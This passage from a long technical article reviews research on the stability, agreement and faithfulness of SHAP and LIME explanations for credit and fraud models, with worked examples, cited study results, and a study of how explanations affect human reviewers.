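Ozechi used ExIFFI, a different explanation method from SHAP. Fraud detection got worse over the same periods as the explanations, so the experiment is good evidence for generating new explanations after each update, but it doesn't show explanations getting worse while accuracy stays steady.

In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) follows a fraud system at an unnamed firm for a year and reports that accuracy held steady at 98.46%, while the share of decisions whose explanations scored below a threshold rose from 11% to 23%. Pathak devised the score, which combines how much the top SHAP features account for, how well SHAP and LIME agree, and how consistent the explanations are from week to week.

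The figures are also inconsistent. Pathak says the system crossed its limit in week 52, but the limit was 25% and the share never went above 23%. The stated rise of 0.8 percentage points a week would add about 41 points over the year, but the paper's table shows a rise of only 12. The paper also says that the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems took effect in August 2026, although the EU had postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The 23% is not a reliable estimate for fraud systems in general.

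A simpler check is to explain each new model's outputs on the same few hundred old payments before its release and compare the main reasons with the previous model's. Between releases, the bank can count how often each reason code appears. A sudden rise in the "new device" code could come from a wave of fraud or a broken data feed, so someone still has to investigate.

Banks now have fewer options for having a cloud provider run all this for them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, closed its explanation service, SageMaker Clarify, to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. Its service for monitoring models over time is also closed to new customers, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*. AWS suggests replacing Clarify with a set of tools that includes the open-source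 SHAP library.

Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI in March 2026 and will shut the service down on 16 March 2027. It suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives. A bank that has used the service can rerun old explanations on it only until the shutdown, so it has until then to recompute a sample of them with an open-source library and check whether the scores match.

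## Whether the same decision gets the same explanation

If the refused applicant asks for her reasons twice, the bank may give her two different lists. The lists could differ because the bank reran LIME or KernelSHAP, which both rely on random samples. They could also differ because it corrected her income by a few pounds between requests, or because it used SHAP the first time and LIME the second. People often call all of these "instability", but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

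### Running the same method twice

A second run of LIME or KernelSHAP draws a different random sample and so gives slightly different scores, even when the model, the case and the settings are the same.

We can use the lender's formula to estimate how large this sampling error can be. Suppose LIME weights all copies equally and each feature is on in about half of them. The best surrogate is then 5 + 40M + 20D, which misses the model's output by 5 points on every copy. The standard error of the score for M, roughly its typical distance from 40, is 10 divided by the square root of the number of copies.

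| Copies | Standard error | Range that covers about 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 38 to 42 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 38.6 to 41.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 39.7 to 40.3 |

Halving the error takes four times as many copies and model runs. All of the error in this example comes from the joint 20 points. Without them, the surrogate would fit perfectly and every run would give 30 and 10. LIME is therefore least repeatable for models that a straight line fits badly.

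A narrow neighbourhood can make the problem worse, because most copies then get very little weight. If there are 30 features and a copy's weight halves for each feature that is switched off, 5,000 copies carry about as much information as 210 equally weighted ones.

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and colleagues proposed two indices, each from 0 to 100, for checking whether repeated LIME runs on the same decision agree. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of listed features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals around the features' scores overlap between two runs.

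They tested the indices on loan data from several Italian financial institutions, using a gradient boosting model with 20 features. They ran LIME ten times on the same applicant under each of two settings, with seven features in each explanation. The explanations were consistent under one setting, but the other, with a badly chosen width and penalty, gave a different surrogate on every run. Each check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for a disputed loan but too slow for every card payment.

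The second index can make noisy scores look stable, because using fewer copies widens the confidence intervals and wide intervals overlap easily. A bank that relies on this index should also record how far the scores moved.

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) trace KernelSHAP's error to how it chooses which coalitions to sample. With 15 features and a sample of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP always includes the 240 that have only one or two features present or absent. It draws the other 960 at random from the more than 32,000 that remain. When there are few enough features to include every coalition, there is no sampling error.

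Exact TreeSHAP has no sampling variation, because it works through every leaf instead of drawing a sample. When Tolay repeated a set of TreeSHAP comparisons on three tree models, the results were identical. The marginal version still needs the same background data each time to reproduce an explanation.

### Repeatable scores can be wrong

The quickest remedy is to fix the random seed. If LIME's first run with 100 copies gives 42 for the missed payment, the same seed will give 42 every time, although the value being estimated is 40. An auditor can reproduce the bank's number but can't tell from it how far off the number is. Running the method with several seeds and reporting the spread is more informative.

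ST-SHAP, a method from Kelodjou and colleagues, removes the randomness in another way. It first includes all the coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, then all those with two, and so on. If the sample contains only complete groups of this kind, every run gives the same scores.

The version that needs the least computation uses only the first group. For each feature, it averages two amounts: how much the feature adds on its own, and how much is lost when it is removed from the full case. It then adds the same correction to every feature's score so that the scores sum to the right total. In the lender's example, the missed payment adds 30 on its own and removing it takes away 50, so its score is 40, which is correct.

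With more features, the shortcut can estimate SHAP scores very poorly. On credit-card default data, Kelodjou and colleagues compared its scores with exact SHAP scores for ten cases. The average R² was 0.94 for a support vector machine and 0.81 for a neural network, but only 0.02 for a random forest, even though the random forest's explanations were perfectly repeatable. An R² of 0 is no better than giving every feature the same score.

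Two methods try to control this error in LIME. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses statistical tests to decide how many copies a stable explanation needs. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) looks for the most stable neighbourhood width at which the surrogate still fits the model well near the case. It requires a good fit because a very wide neighbourhood can produce steady scores that have little to do with this applicant.

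### Stable rankings in credit and fraud data

Some published stability figures measure how explanations vary between retrained models, not between reruns on the same model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data on 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. They ranked each model's features by overall SHAP importance and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

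W was 0.98, and the models were about equally accurate. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. The third-ranked feature was less consistent. It was the latest bill in 56 models and the latest payment in 29. But one feature in the middle of the list took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st out of 79.

W was high partly because many features always ranked near the bottom, such as the columns for very long payment delays, which hardly anyone had. A lender that gives customers four reasons should check agreement in the top four positions instead of W. Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, so these changes aren't necessarily errors in SHAP.

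Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, kept the models fixed and varied the sample of payments. They drew 30 samples of 200 test payments from a dataset of 590,540 online payments and ranked the features by SHAP importance in each sample.

| Model | Version of SHAP | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.99 |
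| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | DeepExplainer | 0.50 |
| Transformer, another neural network | GradientExplainer | 0.51 |
| Graph neural network | KernelSHAP | 1.00 |

Uddin and Aziz suggest that XGBoost did well because TreeSHAP is exact, but that can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP, which samples, got the perfect score. In that test, KernelSHAP explained 64 numbers that the network had computed from the payment data, not the original features, so an analyst could not read the result as reasons for the decision. The low scores for the other two networks are a reason not to document them with a single ranking, but they don't show how much the explanation of one payment would change on a rerun.

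### Nearly identical cases

Even an exact method can give two very similar cases different explanations. Some researchers call consistency across similar cases "robustness" and use "stability" for consistency across reruns on the same case. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola measured robustness as the largest change in an explanation that small changes to the case could produce, and found that neither LIME nor SHAP was robust by this measure. The measure is harsh because a single unusual variant of the case can determine the result. For methods that use random sampling, it also includes some of the variation that would appear between reruns on the same case.

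Tolay's 2026 test avoids both problems by using exact TreeSHAP and averaging over many small changes. It covered 100 records of network traffic, half of them attacks. Tolay randomly changed nine continuous measurements, such as the traffic rate, typically by about 1% of the range spanned by the middle half of each measurement's values. A changed copy counted only if the model still put it in the same class and its attack probability moved by no more than 0.05.

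Tolay then compared the five features with the largest scores before and after the change. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, so replacing one of the five features lowers it from 1 to 0.67.

| Model | Mean overlap, 0.5% changes | Mean overlap, 1% changes | Mean overlap, 2% changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
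| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

With 1% changes, the median comparison showed one feature replaced in XGBoost's list and none in the other two models' lists. The gap between XGBoost and the random forest is so large that Tolay's choice of records is unlikely to explain it. A security team therefore has to weigh stable explanations against speed, because TreeSHAP was hundreds of times faster on XGBoost in the same study.

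XGBoost's full ranking of 39 features changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96, so many of the replacements probably had scores similar to those of the features they replaced. In all three models, the sizes of the scores varied more for attacks than for harmless traffic, and analysts mostly investigate attacks.

In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied noise typical of business records, such as a rounded income. Their index is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the scores to the size of the original scores, with the top features given the most weight. In tests on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, the index depended on the model's complexity and changed when the researchers rebalanced the training data by adding synthetic examples of the rarer outcome.

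Very different changes in the scores can produce the same index value. The refused applicant's scores were +11 for missed payments, +7 for debt, +4 for time in her job and −3 for income. If noise changed the first two to +8 and +10, the index would be 0.73 and debt would become the main reason. If noise shrank all four scores by 27%, the index would also be 0.73, but the order of the reasons would stay the same.

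Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. If the lender treats debt of £9,000 or more as high, one extra pound can raise an applicant's score from 40 to 70, and the explanation should change too. Tolay's limit on changes in the output excludes most but not all such cases.

Suppose another model gives 60 points to anyone with a missed payment, high debt or both, and no points to anyone else. For an applicant with both, an explanation that compares her with someone who has neither attributes 30 points to each. If her debt falls just below the threshold, the output is still 60, but the explanation now attributes all 60 points to the missed payment. Both explanations are right, because her debt no longer triggers the penalty. A smoother model would help keep the explanations consistent, but making only the explainer steadier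 would hide what the model does.

### Two methods, two lists of reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores from different methods incomparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each feature pushed the output.

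The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose SHAP ranks the refused applicant's features as missed payments (+), debt (+), time in job (+) and income (−), while LIME ranks them as missed payments (+), time in job (−), debt (+) and income (−).

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both top-three lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
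| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same direction | 2 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and direction | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all four features | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5 of 6 |

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. One test was on a neural network that used seven features to predict whether a defendant would be rated a high risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. The methods agreed better on which features were in the top five, but this is weak evidence because two random lists of five features out of seven would share 71% on average.

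Disagreement tended to be stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, and stronger still on news text, where each word is a feature. But for images divided into large patches, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90. Sampling error explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and computed KernelSHAP exactly for the seven-feature data.

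Different versions of SHAP can disagree too, as the correlation of 0.49 between two explainers of the same fraud network showed.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals a fault in the model.

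Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to settle them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's often-quoted figure that 86% had no principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Some of these conflicts don't need to be resolved, because methods that measure different things can correctly give different results. Krishna and colleagues' measures would count the fever's +1 from SHAP and −1.4 from LIME as a disagreement, although both scores were correct. It is better to choose what to measure, and therefore which method to use, before running either, because someone who has seen both lists can easily pick the more convenient one.

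*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead. During training, the developer rewards the model when different methods give similar explanations of its output, and can set how much agreement to aim for. A bank can't apply this to a finished model without retraining it. Agreement also doesn't prove that the explanations are right, since LIME and marginal SHAP could agree closely because both run the model on the same kinds of impossible applicant.

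## Whether the scores describe what the model does

A bank can test an explanation's stability by running SHAP again. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does, is harder to test. When the model is a black box, the bank doesn't know how much its 31% estimate depended on each feature, so it has nothing to compare the SHAP scores with.

Checking that the scores add up doesn't help, because wrong scores can have the right total.

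Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation faithful to the model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that faithfulness has many definitions, some of them tied to particular explanation methods. In practice, researchers test it either by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and seeing how the model's output changes, or by building a model or dataset simple enough that they know the correct explanation in advance.

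### Removing the top features

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should change sharply at the start. An insertion test begins with every feature removed and adds them back in the same order. In both tests, the area under the resulting curve is the explanation's grade.

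Like SHAP, these tests need a replacement value for each removed feature. The lender's formula, 10 + 30M + 10D + 20MD, shows how much the choice of value matters for the applicant with both a missed payment and high debt.

| Replacement values | Feature removed first | Output at the start, after one removal and after two |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low debt | Missed payment | 70, 20, 10 |
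| No missed payment, low debt | Debt | 70, 40, 10 |
| Missed payment, low debt | Missed payment | 70, 70, 40 |
| Missed payment, low debt | Debt | 70, 40, 40 |

With the first pair of replacement values, the output falls faster if the missed payment is replaced first, so an explanation that ranks it top does better on the test. With the second pair, an explanation that ranks debt top does better. SHAP's ranking flips in the same way when the reference case changes. A bank that uses the same reference case for SHAP and for the test will therefore tend to get a good result, even if that case was a poor choice.

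The test also uses only how the scores rank the features, so scores of 21 and 20 would get the same grade as scores of 40 and 20.

The same problem affects tests on images, where *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement values. Some replacements are also unrealistic. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) replaces removed features with random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, so a yes-or-no feature could become −0.7. The model was not trained on such values, so if its output drops, the cause may be the unrealistic input rather than the loss of an important feature.

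The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) considers this the underlying weakness of deletion and insertion tests. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong method for explaining image classifiers, which got better grades than leading methods on existing tests. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

Deletion and insertion can also rank explanation methods differently. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP on risk data and found that none was best on every measure. Versions that concentrated the scores on a few features tended to do better on insertion, while versions whose scores changed little when the inputs changed slightly did better on deletion.

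*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises a ranking for the insertion and deletion curves. It measures performance as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. The study uses two kinds of replacement because the results can be sensitive to that choice. A method built for this test should do well on it, but how much a high score means depends on how meaningful the test is.

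### Two scores of zero

A small model avoids these problems because we can work out everything it does. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and gives these outputs:

- f(1,1) = 1
- f(1,0) = 0
- f(0,1) = 0
- f(0,0) = 3

All four cases are equally common, so the average output is 1. To explain the output for (1,1), SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features.

| Known features | Average output |
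|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The average falls by 0.5 if the first feature is added before the second and rises by 0.5 if it is added after. Its SHAP score is the mean of these two changes, which is zero. The second feature scores zero for the same reason.

But changing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. If the lender approves anyone with an output above 0.5, either change turns an approval into a refusal. Both features therefore matter to the decision, even though their scores are zero.

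The zeros come from averaging. Around the applicant, each feature raises the output by 1, but it lowers the output by 3 for someone who lacks the other feature. Sampling error can't be the cause, because the calculation includes every coalition. The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP makes no difference, because the features are independent.

LIME can also give misleading scores here. Its score for each feature is 4p − 3, where p is the share of the weight on copies that keep the feature. The score approaches +1, the correct local effect, as the neighbourhood narrows, but it is zero when p is 0.75. At the LIME library's default width for two columns, the score is about −0.6, which has the wrong sign for a change to this applicant.

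### Relevant features and irrelevant ones

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have published many such examples since 2023. They use a definition from logic to decide which features are relevant. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. In the example with two zeros, the output is guaranteed only when both features are fixed, so both are relevant.

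*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can score zero and an irrelevant one can score above zero, sometimes in the same explanation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0.

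For the case (1,1), SHAP gives all the credit to the second feature, even though the first alone guarantees the output and changing the second does nothing. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with the first known and 1.25 with only the second known. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed before the second and subtracts 0.25 if after, and its score is the average of the two, zero. The second adds 0.5 if it is revealed before the first and nothing if after, so it scores 0.25.

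The problem is possible in many kinds of model, which weakens the objection that these examples are too artificial to matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with continuous inputs and outputs that have no sudden jumps, and SHAP's scores mislead there too. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score of all. These proofs don't show how often the problem occurs in a real credit model, and the 2023 paper leaves the distribution of functions with this problem to future research.

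Another reply, which Létoffé and colleagues quote, is that researchers have used SHAP extensively and made significant discoveries with it, and that the original paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they are right, because a citation count doesn't show whether anyone checked the scores.

A better reply is that relevance is also limited, because it is all or nothing. A feature that moves the output slightly counts as much as one that moves it a lot. For a model with continuous outputs, someone has to choose how large a change counts. If any change counts, every feature with a nonzero coefficient in a linear model is relevant, which is little help to a loan officer whose model uses 200 features.

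### Corrected scores

Huang and Marques-Silva first concluded that Shapley values were the wrong tool. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the scores mislead because the calculation includes sets of features that it should leave out. Later papers, including *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), attribute the problem to the values that SHAP gives to sets of features, but keep Shapley's rule for dividing the credit.

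The corrected version gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the example with two zeros, only the full coalition has a value of 1, so each feature scores 0.5. In the other example, the first feature scores 1 and the second scores 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The corrected scores explain the lender's decision better than SHAP's 40 and 20 do, but they don't show how many points each feature added. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50, the applicant's refusal requires both the missed payment and the high debt, so each gets 0.5. If the limit is 30, the missed payment alone guarantees a refusal, so it gets 1 and the debt gets 0.

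They can also be hard to compute, because this requires checking whether a coalition guarantees the output for every possible applicant, and no fast method exists for complex models. For such models, a program called nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases, so its "guarantee" means only that no case in the sample contradicts it.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top features. The average ranged from 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits to 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the two decision trees they tested, whose averages were 0.84 and about 0.7. The low averages for the other models show that the methods measure different things, but not which one a bank should use.

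### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. It concerns people who use scores to work out how a model would respond if one feature changed. The theorem has four premises:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the gap between the output and the average.
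- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.
- Flexibility: the type of model can take any shape near the case and a different shape further away. Moderately large neural networks can do this.
- Distant background data: at least some of the background cases lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the first two premises. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference case. LIME doesn't meet the first premise, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

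The proof works by altering a model far from the applicant until her score reaches any chosen value, without changing how the model behaves near her. For example, suppose two models use only debt, and half of the background applicants owe £2,000 while the other half owe £20,000. Both models follow straight lines between the amounts in the table.

| Debt | Model A's output | Model B's output |
|---|---|---|
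| £2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| £8,000 | 29 | 31 |
| £9,000 | 30 | 30 |
| £10,000 | 31 | 29 |
| £20,000 | 30 | 30 |

The average output is 20 in both models, so an applicant who owes £9,000 gets +10 for debt in either. If she repays £1,000, her predicted risk falls to 29 in model A but rises to 31 in model B, so she can't tell from the +10 whether repaying would lower it.

The theorem applies to any two behaviours near the applicant. Suppose someone devises a rule that uses the score to decide whether risk rises or falls with debt. In the worst case, the rule's accuracy when risk rises and its accuracy when risk falls add up to no more than 100%, which tossing a coin would also achieve.

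The scores might be much more reliable on many real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves with one randomly chosen coefficient. The sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the curve at the case being explained between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They changed each feature's value by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost all the tests, SHAP's scores were little better than guessing at predicting either result. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none of the methods did well on images. The experiments didn't include gradient-boosted trees, which banks use heavily.

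SHAP probably did poorly partly because the experiment used a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That inference fails even for a linear model. In the earlier income example, SHAP gave +1 to one applicant and −3 to the other, although a higher income would lower the risk for both. Someone who knows that the model is linear can divide each score by the applicant's distance from the average income and recover the correct −0.5 points per £1,000 for both.

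The theorem therefore doesn't apply to linear models, but it still applies to questions about extremely small changes, because SHAP's scores depend on how the model behaves far from the applicant. The model's gradient can answer those questions reliably. To see the effect of a larger change, the user can alter the case and run the model once.

Checking a range of changes takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change too steeply. Their formula implies that five runs would find such an effect over 90% of the time for a single feature. For ten features that vary together, they estimate about 20,000 runs. That is still fewer than the 210,800 that KernelSHAP needs for one explanation with 30 features and 100 background cases, but the number of runs needed for the direct check grows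 exponentially with the number of features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of correlated features across different models can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. This applies, for example, to fraud models that could rely on either a new device or a new location.

### Credit data with a known ranking

Researchers who generate their own data know which features matter. In *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions* (2022), Alonso and Carbó generated 250 datasets that resembled loan records, each with at least 50,000 observations. They made some features less informative by adding noise, removing values or making defaulters and non-defaulters look more alike. They then trained XGBoost and a neural network to predict default, and compared SHAP's overall ranking of the features with the true ranking.

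They also tested permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the predictions get. A score of 1 in the table means the two rankings match.

| Model | Method | Match for the whole ranking | Match with emphasis on the top features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| XGBoost | Permutation importance | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.84 | 0.56 |
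| Neural network | Permutation importance | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The first column of figures overstates how well the rankings match. By a rough calculation, two random rankings of 76 features, the number in one of the datasets, would score about 0.7 on the whole ranking but only about 0.2 when the score emphasizes the top features. SHAP clearly found real information, but individual errors could be large. In the 76-feature dataset, it ranked the most important feature first, but ranked the second 10th and the third 15th. Across all the datasets, its scores for matching XGBoost's top features ranged from 0.34 to 0.87.

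The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because correlations between features stayed within about 0.1 of zero. In a shorter article, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, the same economists describe a dataset in which the ten most important features had an average correlation of 0.4. SHAP ranked the feature that was truly second in importance third, and the one that was truly third eighth. The economists consider the accuracy reasonably high given the difficulty of the task.

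An error in this test can come from the model rather than from SHAP. If XGBoost didn't use the second most important feature, a faithful explanation would rank that feature low. The neural network predicted default less accurately than XGBoost, which may be why its explanations matched the true ranking less well. The test also compares rankings over whole datasets, so it can't show whether the reasons given for any one refusal were right.

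### Uninformative features with high scores

The opposite error is also possible, because a feature that doesn't predict the outcome on its own can get a high score. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's current account balance, which depends partly on how well she manages money and partly on how recently she was paid. The date of her last payday doesn't predict whether she will default, but the model can use it to adjust the balance and get a cleaner measure of how she manages money. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable.

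Wilming and colleagues analyse the simplest version, in which one feature is the signal plus noise and the other is just the noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the features are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. When both features average zero, marginal SHAP gives them scores of +3 and −2, so the uninformative second feature gets a score twice the size of the output.

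A deletion test wouldn't detect this, because removing the noise feature changes the output from 1 to 3. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas showing that a standard version of the test has the same problem. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular explanation methods perform poorly on such data. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the tests to nonlinear image problems.

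Whether this is an error depends on the definition of importance. Wilming and colleagues consider a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. By that standard, payday should score zero. But the model uses payday, so a score of zero would misdescribe it. The −2 is faithful to the model, but it becomes misleading when somebody concludes from it that applicants' paydays affect whether they repay.

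### Effects in the data

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested whether people can draw such conclusions from SHAP and LIME. They simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and chose the true effect of each feature. They then trained a neural network that predicted approval with 86% accuracy.

One simulated applicant is married and has no late payments. His credit score should matter most, and being married should help him. SHAP instead ranked his lack of late payments first and gave being married a negative score. Across 100 applicants, SHAP did no better than random numbers at finding the direction or the order of the true effects. LIME, with its binning of numerical features turned off, did better than SHAP.

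The test was repeated on 100 simpler datasets with independent features, no noise and a linear rule for the outcome. With more than about 20 features, SHAP generally got the direction right less than half the time, and LIME did only slightly better.

Much of SHAP's failure has the same cause as the two income scores of +1 and −3. A SHAP score measures the effect of differing from the average, so its sign depends on whether the applicant is above or below it. When Ragodos and colleagues divided the scores in the loan data by the applicant's difference from the average, the average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one rose from near 0 to about 0.6. But the directions for being married and having a cosigner became less accurate. John's negative score for being married also can't be explained by his position relative to the average, because a married applicant is always above the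 average of a yes-or-no feature. The network had probably learned something different from the true rule.

### The question a score answers

Defenders of SHAP can accept all these results, because none of them shows an error in the calculation. A Shapley value correctly gives a feature's share of the difference between this output and the average, under a stated rule for dividing that difference. The errors come from using the score to answer a different question, as in the case with two zeros.

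| Question about the case (1,1) | Answer | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the gap from the average does each feature get? | None, because the output equals the average | SHAP |
| What happens if the first feature changes? | The output falls from 1 to 0 | Run the model once |
| Which features guarantee the output? | Both together | Check the sufficient sets |
| Does the first feature affect the outcome in real life? | The model can't show this | Collect evidence about people |

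To make the question behind a score clear, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions that went into it.

The defence of the mathematics is sound, but users can still misread the scores if they don't know which question they are asking. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, most of them from leading journals. In 42% of the papers, the researchers treated explanations of a model as findings about the data. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

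## How explanations affect the people who review decisions

An explanation might prompt a loan officer to check the credit file, or it might just make her more confident that the model is right. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare people who see only the model's output with people who also see an explanation. Otherwise, any help that comes from the output itself looks like a benefit of the explanation.

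### Eight versions of SHAP and 37 reviewers

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues made this comparison for their eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features. They asked 37 people to review cases from five datasets, covering maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of lending. Five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts, and 25 had experience with Shapley-based explanations.

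For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the raw data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP scores and short written reasons based on those scores. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers collected 3,735 reviews and adjusted the results for case difficulty and participants' experience.

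The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Version of SHAP | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed baseline, means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
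| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. If a reviewer felt strongly confident about 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean feeling that way about roughly 51% of cases with one.

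The study was not precise enough to rule out a useful effect on accuracy. By a rough calculation from its standard errors, a reviewer who is normally right 70% of the time could have been right anywhere from 61% to 77% of the time with conditional SHAP. The model's errors had a much larger effect. Reviewers were less likely to be right the further the model's score was from the truth. Professional analysts were no more accurate than the other reviewers.

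Reviewers gained the most confidence from the explanations that were computed least accurately and so were most likely to rank the wrong feature first. The amortised explainers that produced the scores matched KernelSHAP's top feature in 63% of cases for conditional SHAP and 53% for search counterfactuals, compared with at least 80% for every other version.

The usual quality metrics would not have predicted how people reacted. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test and filtered conditional SHAP did best on the insertion test, yet reviewers found these two versions the most confusing. When the researchers compared individual cases, no metric was associated with greater clarity or confidence. They also report that explanations concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use. They recommend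 using such metrics to debug explanations and testing with people whether the explanations are useful.

Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has no obvious commercial reason to report that explanations don't help. But Feedzai staff also worked on the two earlier fraud experiments described next, so the three studies are not independent.

### Fraud analysts and a realistic share of fraud

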